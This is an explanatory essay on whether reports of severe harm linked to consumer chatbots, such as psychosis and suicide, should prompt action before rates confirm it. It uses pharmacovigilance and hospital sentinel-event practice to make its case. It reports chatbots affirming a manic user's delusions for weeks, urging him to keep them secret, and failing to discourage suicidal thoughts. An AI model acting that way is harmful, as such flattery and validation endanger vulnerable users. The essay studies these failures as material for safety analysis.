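# When severe case reports about deployed AI should lead to action before statistics confirm the harm

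## What case reports, signals and trends can each tell

A company that has released an AI system to the public sometimes learns that a user has suffered severe harm, and must decide what to do long before anyone can establish whether the system was responsible. Drug regulators have faced the same decision for decades. Most of the vocabulary comes from their field, pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale.

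This section uses an invented example to define its terms. A company runs a chatbot with 300 million weekly users. (ChatGPT had 1.2 billion in early November 2026, according to an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry cited in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).) In one month the company receives five reports. A psychiatrist describes a patient she admitted with delusions that the chatbot had affirmed for weeks. Three families write about relatives who became psychotic during near-constant use, a pattern informally called "AI psychosis". A father writes that his son has died by suicide, and encloses the conversations. Meanwhile, the company's filters flag the same share of conversations for distress as before, complaints are steady, and neither suicide rates nor psychiatric admissions have risen in any country where the chatbot is popular.

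Each of the five is a case report, a detailed account of one person or event in which someone suspects that a product caused harm. In its 2005 guidance for drug makers, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks that such a report cover when the symptoms began, the dose and duration, the patient's condition beforehand, other medicines, the basis for the diagnosis, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug. A comparable report about a chatbot would include the model version, the hours of use, any psychiatric history and the conversations. By that standard, the father's letter is more useful than a family's letter with no transcript. Several similar reports form a case series. The four accounts of psychosis form one, but the suicide probably belongs in another unless the son's conversations also show delusions.

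Hospitals use the term "sentinel event" for a single event so serious that it calls for an immediate investigation, however often such events occur. The Joint Commission, which accredits American health care organisations, applies the term to a safety event that reaches a patient and results in death, permanent harm or severe harm, unless the event stems mainly from the natural course of the illness. The commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) requires the organisation to investigate at once, then produce an analysis of causes and a plan of correction within 45 business days. The commission's examples include a death from self-inflicted injury within seven days of discharge from inpatient care, and the hospital must do the analysis even if no one has shown that its care was at fault. A chatbot company that adopted the category would have to do the same for the son's death. Sentinel event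 reports cannot show how common such harm is, however. Facilities voluntarily reported 1,575 events in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *11 most common sentinel events in 2024*, and the commission warns against inferring frequencies or trends from that number.

A signal is information suggesting a new harmful effect that is plausible enough to need checking but not yet established. The FDA accepts that even one well-documented case can be a signal, particularly if the harm came back when the patient resumed the drug, or if the event almost never happens without it. Psychosis and suicide do happen without chatbots, so the company's five reports are weaker evidence than five cases of an otherwise unheard-of condition would be. They would still pass the usual test, because the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which sets much of the field's terminology,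 requires only that the suspicion be likely enough "to justify verificatory action", as quoted in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a 2024 review of drug-report statistics by Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, gives a longer version that adds "and, when necessary, remedial actions". Much of the dispute about AI is over remedial action, since hardly anyone objects to checking.

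To know whether five is a lot, the company needs a background rate, meaning how often the harm occurs in similar people who do not use the product. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 such people have a first psychotic episode each year. Then 300 million users would have 90,000 episodes a year, or 7,500 a month, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would, by coincidence, have spent the week before their episode talking to it, so such cases alone do not show that the chatbot causes psychosis.

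To calculate a rate, the company also needs a denominator, the number of people, conversations or (for a vehicle) miles exposed. Including many light users in it can hide a high rate among heavy users. Five reports among 300 million users is a rate of one in 60 million. But if all five people were among the one million who use the chatbot for more than three hours a day, the rate in that group is one in 200,000, which is 300 times higher.

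A population trend is a change over time in how often a harm occurs in a whole population, such as a change in the national suicide rate. The father's letter is evidence about what happened to one person, whereas a flat national rate is evidence about whether the combined effect of all causes, including the chatbot, has changed. If the chatbot caused 50 additional psychotic episodes a month, the monthly total among its users would rise from 7,500 to 7,550.

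### How spontaneous reporting works

Pharmacovigilance relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send to the regulator or a national centre when they suspect that a medicine caused harm. Nobody tracks the people who took the drug without problems, and many who had problems never report them. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year. The FDA warns that the new system contains duplicates, that staff have not verified its contents, that a report does not establish causation, and that the reports cannot be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

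What analysts can calculate is whether a complaint turns up unusually often among the reports about one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the event, b the number of other reports about the drug, c the number of reports that link all other drugs to the event, and d the number of remaining reports. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a widely used rule that flags a drug-event combination for review if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a check against chance) is at least 4.

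Suppose a similar database existed for consumer software. It holds 200 serious complaints about the chatbot, of which 4 mention psychosis, and 10,000 about other products, of which 50 do. The proportions are 2% and 0.5%, so the PRR is 4, and the combination passes all three tests. The PRR cannot measure risk, because the formula doesn't include the number of users, and the result would be the same if the chatbot had 300 thousand users or 300 million.

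Drug regulators try to estimate from sales or prescriptions how many people took a drug and for how long, which case reports alone don't show. The FDA recommends dividing the number of reports by estimated national exposure, but it insists that the result is a reporting rate and not an incidence rate, which is the rate at which new cases actually occur. The exposure estimates are rough, and they usually include people who took too little of the drug to be at risk.

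An AI company can count its users and their hours precisely, but it can't count psychotic episodes and deaths the same way because they happen outside the product. When someone stops using the product because they are in hospital, their logs look the same as those of someone who has lost interest.

Under-reporting makes the count of cases too low. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared the reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection with those that reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, or 85% for specific serious reactions. At those rates, the company's five reports would represent between about 30 and 80 cases. This range is only an illustration, because doctors know where to report a drug reaction, while few people know where to report harm from a chatbot.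 A higher estimate of the number of cases also doesn't make it more likely that the chatbot caused any of them.

Under-reporting also limits what a comparison with the background rate can show. In the FDA's view, a reporting rate above the background rate can be a strong warning, because the true rate is presumably higher still. But a reporting rate below the background rate does not show that the product is safe, so a company would be making an elementary mistake if it were reassured by four reports of psychosis against an expected 7,500 episodes.

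Publicity, by contrast, can increase the number of reports. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients on the antidepressant venlafaxine to a different generic version, which the authorities described as pharmaceutically identical. Newspapers and then television news interviewed patients who blamed the new pills for side effects. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) found in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* that the national centre received 6 reports a month before any coverage and about 79 a month during the television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces symptoms or leads people to blame the medicine for ordinary ones. Their counts don't distinguish new symptoms from old ones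 that patients had not thought to report, and some complaints the bulletins hadn't mentioned, such as dizziness, also rose. A larger episode followed a change to the inactive ingredients of Levothyrox, a thyroid drug, in France in 2017. Patients reported some 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected in the country that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, and investigators could find no pharmacological explanation.

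A television programme about the invented chatbot could do the same. If it prompted 20 more people to report psychosis, the PRR would jump from 4 to about 22 with no change in the product. But not every report that follows a news story should be dismissed, because when most cases go unreported, publicity also brings real ones to light. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found this bias less important for detecting signals than previously thought.

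They also point out that spontaneous reports work best for events that are rare and usually caused by a drug, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. Health care databases, which record people with and without the exposure, work better for events that are common even without the drug. Suicide and psychosis are closer to the common kind, which makes it harder to rely on chatbot cases.

Reporting for AI is at an earlier stage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a government-run system with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It proposed starting with a narrow list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made the important reports hard to find among the irrelevant ones. The existing example it describes, the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), relies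 mostly on the press, so an incident generally has to be publicized to be included.

### Two ways of being wrong

A false alarm is a signal that led to action or alarm although the product did not cause the harm. The company can also make the opposite error and fail to act on a true signal. People remember this error from thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects.

Suppose that over the years the company receives 100 clusters of reports like this one, and that the chatbot is to blame in 20. If the company acts whenever a cluster has three or more reports, it might catch 18 of the 20 but also act on 40 of the 80 clusters where the chatbot wasn't to blame. If it waits for ten reports, it might act on only 5 of those 80 but catch only 9 of the 20. With the same reports to go on, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

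Drug regulators face this trade-off in their statistics. A lower threshold flags more combinations of drugs and suspected side effects for staff to follow up. Narrowing the comparison reduces the noise but can hide a real effect. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that harms the heart. Its signal could vanish if analysts compare it only with other cancer drugs, since many of those harm the heart too.

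The trade-off holds when the evidence is fixed. Medical records, full transcripts or a better comparison group can reduce both errors at once. So can reading the reports carefully, if the company has only been counting them. But better evidence takes time to collect, and people keep using the product in the meantime.

### What "action" can mean

For a suspect medicine, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, describe a range of responses: a warning on the label, a new contraindication (a group of patients who should not take it), a letter to health professionals, leaving the choice to the patient, and in the most serious cases withdrawal. An AI developer has a comparable range, here in rough order from lightest to heaviest:

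1. Investigate. Staff read the conversations, look for similar cases, and run the same model again on the same conversation to see how often it repeats the behaviour, which is known as a replay.
2. Warn users, their families or doctors.
3. Change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation.
4. Retrain the model, for instance to reduce sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or unwell.
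5. Restrict some users, such as minors or people whose messages suggest psychosis, or limit how long they can go on.
6. Roll back to an earlier model for everyone.
7. Withdraw the product, or the feature at issue.

The order roughly reflects how much each step takes away from users, not how easily the developer can undo it. A new system prompt and a rollback are both reversible measures, changes that the developer can undo quickly and with little effort, although a rollback affects every user. Retraining is slower and may change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A public warning takes almost no effort to issue, but the New Zealand figures suggest that it would be hard to take back and would distort the next month's reports.

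People who argue about whether to "act" often have different steps in mind. Someone who urges the company to act on the father's letter may want an investigation and a change to the system prompt, while a person who replies that five reports prove nothing may be thinking of withdrawal. They might agree on every item in the list if they went through it. Any remaining disagreement is mostly about the middle and lower steps, which change the product for many people based on a suspicion.

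There are three competing views on when a developer should act on reports of severe harm. One is that a single severe, well-documented case is reason enough to act, even if the rate of harm has not changed. Another is that the developer should investigate but leave the product unchanged until the rate of harm among users exceeds the background rate. The third is that each measure needs its own threshold of evidence, based on the harm that could come from mistakenly taking it or mistakenly holding off. The developer would then take a measure once the signal is likely enough to be real that the measure can be expected to do more good than harm.

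## The view that one severe case is enough to act

The idea that one bad outcome can be enough to demand a response comes from *Measuring the quality of medical care* (Rutstein, Berenberg and colleagues, 1976), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that proposed counting the illnesses, disabilities and early deaths that good care should have prevented. The article listed conditions for which a single case would justify asking "Why did it happen?" For other conditions, it proposed watching for critical increases in the rate. Since the original proposal did not apply the single-case standard to every harm, anyone who wants to apply it to AI has to say which harms it covers.

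That list has to be short. *Sentinel health events as indicators of unmet needs* applied the idea to New York State's hospital records for 1983 and found more than 17,000 possibly avoidable deaths, about 47 a day, and more than 336,000 cases of potentially preventable disease. Investigating each one would have been impractical, so the researchers compared rates between groups of patients instead of treating each case as a warning.

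### What a hospital must do after one event

The Joint Commission has had a policy on sentinel events since 1996. After such an event, a hospital must first stabilise the patient, tell the family what happened and begin investigating. It then has 45 business days to complete its analysis. If the hospital is unsure whether an event qualifies, the commission presumes that it needs a full analysis.

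Most hospitals carry out a root-cause analysis to find the underlying conditions that allowed the event to happen. Investigators keep asking "Why?" about each step that led to the event until they reach causes in the hospital's systems. They are not supposed to stop at the nurse or doctor who made the last mistake.

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, give an illustrative case involving an AI tool that helps clinicians with prescriptions. A patient asks for a refill of methotrexate, a drug with a well-known risk of being taken daily when it should be taken weekly. The tool recommends the wrong schedule because it relied on a pill bottle from elsewhere that indicated daily doses. It relied on the bottle because the patient's medication history had not transferred completely. The proposed remedies, which include an automatic check on dosing frequency and a pharmacist's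 review of high-risk refills, do not depend on knowing how many other patients received the same advice.

The hospital must also produce a plan that states who will make each change, by when, and how the hospital will tell whether it worked. At least one change must rate as intermediate or stronger on a standard scale, which ranks redesigning equipment above retraining staff.

In January 2027 the commission will replace its list of events with 28 "serious reportable events" and three events involving harm to staff. The National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives two main criteria for the 28. The event must be serious, and psychological harm can qualify as serious. It must also be largely preventable, meaning accepted standards of care would probably have prevented it. Nine of the 28 count whatever the outcome, even if someone caught the error before it reached the patient.

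### The argument in four steps

Applied to an AI product, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some harms are so severe and so avoidable that they should almost never happen.
2. One instance proves that the safeguards against such a harm can fail.
3. The same fault is present in every copy of the product.
4. Waiting for a rate therefore means waiting for more victims.

Psychosis alone is a poor candidate for a harm that should almost never happen, because 7,500 of the invented chatbot's 300 million users would have a first episode every month even without the chatbot. A better candidate is a chatbot telling a plainly psychotic user, for weeks, that his delusions are true. This definition depends on what the product did, like those of the nine hospital events that count whatever the outcome. The company could still dispute that the event was preventable, because chatbot developers have few accepted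 standards to be judged against, whereas hospitals have decades of them.

Defining the event this way also makes it easier to show that a safeguard failed. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), a case report co-written by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT validated these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. It continued to confirm them while he was in a psychiatric ward, and his psychiatrist found no sign in the log that ChatGPT had ever treated his state as a concern.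 He recovered and had a full-time job seven months after leaving hospital.

The man was under a lot of stress at the time, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in the family, and nobody can know whether he would have become manic without ChatGPT. But the company wouldn't need to know that to conclude that its safeguards had failed, because a safeguard that doesn't respond when it should has failed whether or not a response would have prevented the harm.

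One conversation log can also hold more evidence than the phrase "a single case" suggests. Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of catching each message that shows psychosis, independently of earlier messages. The probability that it misses 40 such messages in a row is ½ to the power of 40, or about one in a trillion, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a log even among 300 million users. A company that found one should suspect that something about this kind of conversation defeats the safeguard, perhaps its length or its gradual drift away from ordinary topics, and that other users are having similar conversations. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how organisations can learn from events too rare to give them much experience.

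A single bad reply is much weaker evidence. Østergaard's editorial *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) cites a report that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. If one reply in a million went wrong, ChatGPT would give more than 2,500 bad replies a day. The developer already knows that a system of that size can fail, so the second step needs a failure that was sustained, or one that a specific safeguard should have made impossible.

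### Why one model differs from one hospital

Applying the argument to AI most strengthens its claim that every copy has the same fault. If a nurse gives the wrong drug because two bottles on one ward look alike, the hospital next door may store its bottles differently, so the event is a warning about one ward or perhaps one supplier. By contrast, everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot uses the same trained model, usually with much the same system prompt. Williams and Scurrell (2026) add in *The Watchtower Imperative* that a few companies dominate the market, so an error in one model can reach users of every age at the same time.

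Suppose a fault severely harms one in every million people exposed to it. A hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year would expect one case every 50 years, and might reasonably decide that other problems were more urgent. A company whose chatbot has 300 million users would expect 300 cases. After a single report, the company can't tell whether there will be 300 cases or only this one, but it knows that if the fault is real, every user is already exposed to it.

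This affects how the company should count incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether harm from one model, spread across many people, is one incident or many. If the four reports of psychosis in the invented example stem from the same fault, the company has one defect with four known victims, and four divided by 300 million is a poor basis for deciding whether to repair it.

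Every copy has the fault, but it doesn't appear in every conversation. Mui and colleagues point out that failures can depend on the user's prompts, hidden instructions, settings and the design of the interface, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce them later. Developers also replace their models. The Danish man became ill during the tariff dispute of spring 2025, and the case report appeared in August 2026. By then the fault might have gone, or it might have survived into a newer version, so a company that receives such a report has to check whether its current model still has the fault.

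Scale also affects the remedy, because a developer can correct the model for all its users in a day, while a hospital's correction protects only its own patients until other hospitals copy it. A mistaken correction to the model reaches all users just as quickly.

If the hypothetical chatbot caused 50 additional psychotic episodes a month, about 50 more people would become ill each month the company waited for clearer statistics. Drug regulators have sometimes waited years after the first reported deaths before withdrawing a medicine. But if the chatbot isn't responsible, waiting spares its users a pointless change, and the argument so far includes no way to weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

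### Who argues this way about AI

Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University, first warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He later called that warning speculation, since there were no cases yet. By the time he wrote *Chatbots and delusions* there were several, and he asked what people should do "in the absence of firm evidence". He recommended great care with chatbots for anyone who knows they are vulnerable to psychosis or bipolar disorder because of their own illness or a family history. He also recommended that psychiatric services teach this to patients and relatives, and wanted governments to require "psychological safety tests" before a chatbot goes on sale.

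In the editorial, Østergaard also described a small test in which he opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be in at least the early stages of mania. The chatbot encouraged his elated mood, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He acknowledged that this was only one conversation and that his prompts might have steered the chatbot toward these responses.

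Østergaard has given advice without claiming that the harm is proven. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he was "quite certain" that chatbots could cause delusions but called his personal opinion "quite uninteresting", because researchers still had to test the hypothesis. He proposed clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments with volunteers, none of which would measure how common the harm is. He was firmer after he and his colleagues found 38 apparent cases in Danish psychiatric records. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he argued that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, while accepting that the study had not shown causation. He also urged clinicians to discuss chatbot use with their patients.

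Østergaard was responding to a series of cases, not just one, and what he asks of patients and clinicians takes very little effort. The Danish man's case shows why it is worthwhile. He mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the emergency department, but the staff didn't follow it up, and his psychiatrist read the log only months after he had gone home. The log allowed the psychiatrist to settle on one of two possible diagnoses, a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. The case also shows the limit of warning vulnerable people, since this man had no reason to think he was one of them. Only a change to the product or a warning to everybody would have reached him.

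Williams and Scurrell come closer to a formal rule by proposing that independent evaluators keep testing and monitoring AI systems already in use, and escalate findings by severity instead of the number of incidents. One high-severity incident would justify escalation when a large number of minor ones would not. The evaluators would send their findings to the company, the relevant sector regulator and national cybersecurity bodies.

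In this scheme, severity depends partly on the user. Williams and Scurrell identify five factors that affect how dangerous the same output is, including how well the person understands what the system is and how much power they have to act on its advice. Their example of a high-severity incident combines poor understanding with a lot of power, such as a chatbot misleading an elderly person with declining cognition who still controls their savings. A teenager who died after using a companion chatbot would not fit that example, because the paper rates adolescents as vulnerable for other reasons, including weaker self-control and the risk that the chatbot replaces their friends. A working rule would have to specify how much a death counts on its own. Williams and Scurrell describe the five factors as untested hypotheses. They also keep a role for statistics, because they want regulators to add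 up minor signals to detect harms that accumulate slowly.

Mui and colleagues propose that a single AI-related error or near miss in a clinic should trigger a no-blame review. They argue that monitoring a model's average performance rarely explains why a particular failure happened. Staff would save the prompt, the output, the model version and any logs before they were lost. So far there is little evidence that this works: two clinicians, whose initials match those of two of the paper's authors, classified five illustrative cases and agreed on every point. The proposal also excludes patients' own use of consumer chatbots, the source of most reported psychosis cases.

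Some laws already require a report after a single severe event. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act treats one death to which an AI system "directly or indirectly" led as a serious incident, which must be reported within 10 days. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a draft of the accompanying code of practice would have signatories provide a root-cause analysis and reconstruct the chain of events as far as they can. California's SB 53 also sets a deadline for reporting single events, normally 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it covers events such as catastrophic risks and loss of control of a model, and one user's suicide would not clearly qualify.

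### Whether one case justifies more than an investigation

Someone could accept all four steps and still deny that the company should withdraw its chatbot. Rutstein and colleagues thought a single case justified asking why it happened, which is a much smaller step than taking a product off the market. Similarly, the Joint Commission does not let a sentinel event by itself affect a hospital's accreditation, although a wilful failure to respond to one can. If the investigators conclude that no improvement would have made the event less likely, the hospital can explain why it is changing nothing. Withdrawal would also take the chatbot away from everyone who benefits from it. Aarhus University reports that some psychiatric patients use chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

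This objection succeeds against withdrawal but is weaker against smaller measures, because the product stays in use during an investigation. At 50 additional episodes a month, about 100 more people would become ill during an investigation that lasted the full nine weeks. A hospital that suspects an infusion pump of delivering the wrong dose takes it out of service and uses another, without waiting for the engineers' report.

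The Joint Commission makes a similar distinction. It generally doesn't visit a hospital that has reported a sentinel event, but if it suspects a continuing "Immediate Threat to Health or Safety", its leaders can authorise an unannounced inspection. The decision depends on whether other patients are still at risk. A serious accident may leave no continuing danger, for example if its cause was a power failure that has since been repaired. A fault in a chatbot remains a danger as long as the company keeps running the same model, so the case for an interim safeguard is often stronger for AI than for a hospital.

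The right safeguard depends on what the company finds when it first reads the conversations, which need not take more than a day or two. Suppose the son in the invented example repeatedly expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot carried on as if he had not. The company could limit long sessions in which a user expresses such thoughts and direct those users to human help while it investigates. If the behaviour began with a recent update, the company could return to the earlier model. Both measures are reversible. If the chatbot had instead responded each time by urging him to seek help, the death would be just as serious, but the company would have little reason to change anything before the investigation ended.

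An interim safeguard also needs an end, or it becomes permanent by default. After a sentinel event, the commission has the hospital track at least one numerical measure of its correction for at least 120 days, ideally with a numerator and a denominator. A chatbot company could act on one case, but it would need a rate to tell whether the action worked.

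## The view that action should wait for rates

A company that needs a rate to tell whether its correction worked arguably also needs one to tell whether a correction was necessary. On this view, the company in the invented example should investigate its five reports but not change the chatbot until a rate shows that something is wrong. A change made on suspicion could take something useful away from millions of people, and a false alarm can itself do harm. The main argument for waiting is about evidence, because when a product has a billion users, terrible things happen to some of them every day, whatever the product does.

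### How many deaths coincidence would produce

Take ChatGPT, with its 1.2 billion weekly users. The world suicide rate in 2021 was 8.8 per 100,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024). If ChatGPT neither caused nor prevented any suicides, and its users had the average risk, the expected number of deaths among them would be:

1,200,000,000 × 8.8 ÷ 100,000 = 105,600 a year

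That is about 2,000 a week, and since these are weekly users, most of them would have used ChatGPT in their last days. In November 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, the same calculation gave about 70,000 a year. Growth in use alone would therefore have raised the number of people who die by suicide soon after using ChatGPT by half in about a year. If one bereaved family in a thousand found the conversations and contacted a lawyer or a journalist, about two new cases would emerge each week even if the chatbot were harmless.

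The estimate is rough. The rate of 8.8 per 100,000 is adjusted for age, and the unadjusted rate is about 9.2, based on the 727,000 suicides in the World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* and a world population of about 7.9 billion. The expected number of suicides also depends on where the users live. It would be about 79,000 at South America's rate of 6.6 and about 133,000 at Europe's rate of 11.1. Young children rarely die by suicide and rarely use chatbots, so leaving them out would raise the estimate. But some of the 1.2 billion users may be the same people counted twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledges duplicates from multiple accounts and devices in its own research. None of these corrections would reduce the expected number of suicides to a handful.

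Coincidence can also explain why some of the people who died had discussed suicide with the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of potential suicide planning and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Awesome Capital's *AI Psychosis* (2025), a blog's copy of an article from the medical news site Medscape. People in these states may confide in whatever they talk to most. Coincidence less easily explains a chatbot's reply that encourages them, so the father's transcripts are stronger evidence than the fact that his son used the product.

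### Why heavy users and published cases are unrepresentative

The calculation assumes average users, but people who spend hours a day with a chatbot may have been lonely, sleepless or unwell to begin with. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 who were screened for early symptoms of psychosis. Those with elevated scores were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI. But among people who had tried it, 22% of those with elevated scores used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. People with higher scores were also more likely to use AI for emotional support.

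A difference like this can make a harmless product look dangerous. In the survey, 47% of the people who used chatbots several times a day had elevated scores, against 26% of less frequent users. Suppose that people with elevated scores are ten times as likely to have a psychotic episode in the next year, and that chatbots have no effect on that risk. The frequent users would still have episodes at about 1.6 times the rate of the others.

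But this kind of selection could raise the ratio to only about 1.8, even if every episode occurred among people with elevated scores. A company that found a tenfold difference would need another explanation, either that its chatbot contributed or that heavy users differ in ways the questionnaire missed. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the symptoms led to heavy use or the reverse.

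Clinical cases have the same ambiguity. Keith Sakata, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, treated 12 patients whose psychosis seemed closely tied to intensive chatbot use. Some had recently lost a job, used alcohol or stimulants, or had a mood disorder, and many had been isolated and sleeping badly. Any of these could make a person ill and also lead them to talk to a chatbot late at night. According to Awesome Capital, symptoms in several cases intensified over a few days of sustained use, whereas first episodes usually build up over months. Chatbot use could explain that speed, but so could stimulants or several nights without sleep.

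Journalists then select from these cases again. They are more likely to report a death with a transcript than a user who felt a bit worse for a month or someone whom a chatbot persuaded to ring a helpline, so press coverage tends to miss any deaths that chatbots prevent. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases compiled from news stories contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms.

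Readers may also overestimate how common the published cases are. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "availability" to mean judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, published in 1973, people listened to lists of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People asked to recall the names remembered about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the others. Of 99 people asked instead whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

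In 1999 Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, extended the idea from individual judgement to public debate. In an "availability cascade", people who know little about a risk treat other people's concern as evidence for it, and some doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Each repetition makes the risk easier to bring to mind, and so more believable. Kuran and Sunstein supported this with a theoretical argument and case studies, not experiments. One case was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to buried chemical waste, where they thought the alarm was greater than the evidence of harm justified. They accepted that a cascade can also draw attention to a real danger that people had neglected. If worry about chatbots has spread this way, the amount of worry is poor evidence of risk, but the cases that started it could still be genuine.

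### Counting harm and exposure separately

Reports also increase when more people use a product. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities, which one can write as:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Suppose use of a chatbot triples, each conversation becomes half as dangerous, and publicity doubles the share of harms that people report. The number of reports would triple (3 × ½ × 2), and a newspaper might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become more dangerous.

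The proposed solution is to estimate exposure and harm separately for two periods and compare the trends. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, the problem is "escalating". If exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, it is "mitigating". Two more categories cover falling exposure, and a problem is "unclassifiable" if the data can't support an answer.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a harm whenever the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, whether or not the user was injured.

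| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual incidents left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The press-based count rose almost tenfold, but it included only four incidents over the two years. According to the estimates, harmful responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the average conversation became safer. After allowing for uncertainty, the method gave a 59% chance that the problem was mitigating and a 10% chance that it was escalating. The remaining 31% could not be classified.

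Those estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data. The exposure figure starts from the company's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The harm figure uses the company's tests of how different models respond to "challenging" conversations, so it probably overstates how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues then assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar to OpenAI's.

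The result also supports waiting less than it first appears to. The estimated share of harmful responses stayed at 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, then dropped to 20% in August 2025 and 8% in October, when OpenAI introduced new versions of its model. If those numbers are roughly right, the rate improved because the company changed the product. Meanwhile, the absolute number of harmful responses rose, and the label "mitigating" does not establish whether 4 million is tolerable.

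A failure rate of 60% would partly support the argument for waiting. If most conversations about suicide received a bad response, many people who later died would have received one by chance, so finding one in the son's transcripts would be weak evidence that it caused his death. But a chatbot that fails that often needs repair anyway, and the developer can measure its failure rate by testing the model, perhaps in days, without waiting for mortality statistics. Someone who would act on a rate of bad responses is therefore fairly close to someone who would act on one case, because the long delays come from insisting on a rate of deaths or illness.

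### What sceptical psychiatrists doubt

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about "AI psychosis", but it did not arrive. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he warned that press reports may leave out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia. He and two co-authors distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play. A catalyst triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier worsens an existing illness, a co-author helps develop a harmful story over time, and an object becomes what the delusion is about. Torous is comfortable calling the catalyst role "very rare".

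In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) applied these categories to patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022, they found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in 6 and a catalyst in 3.

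The true share is probably higher than 0.013%. The study could only count a case if a clinician had learned about the patient's chatbot use and recorded it, which staff often don't do. The denominator also includes patients treated for conditions other than psychosis and covers a period before most people had used a chatbot. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, when it is hardest to know whether the illness would have developed anyway. Still, the study is some evidence against a large hidden epidemic, at least at that hospital.

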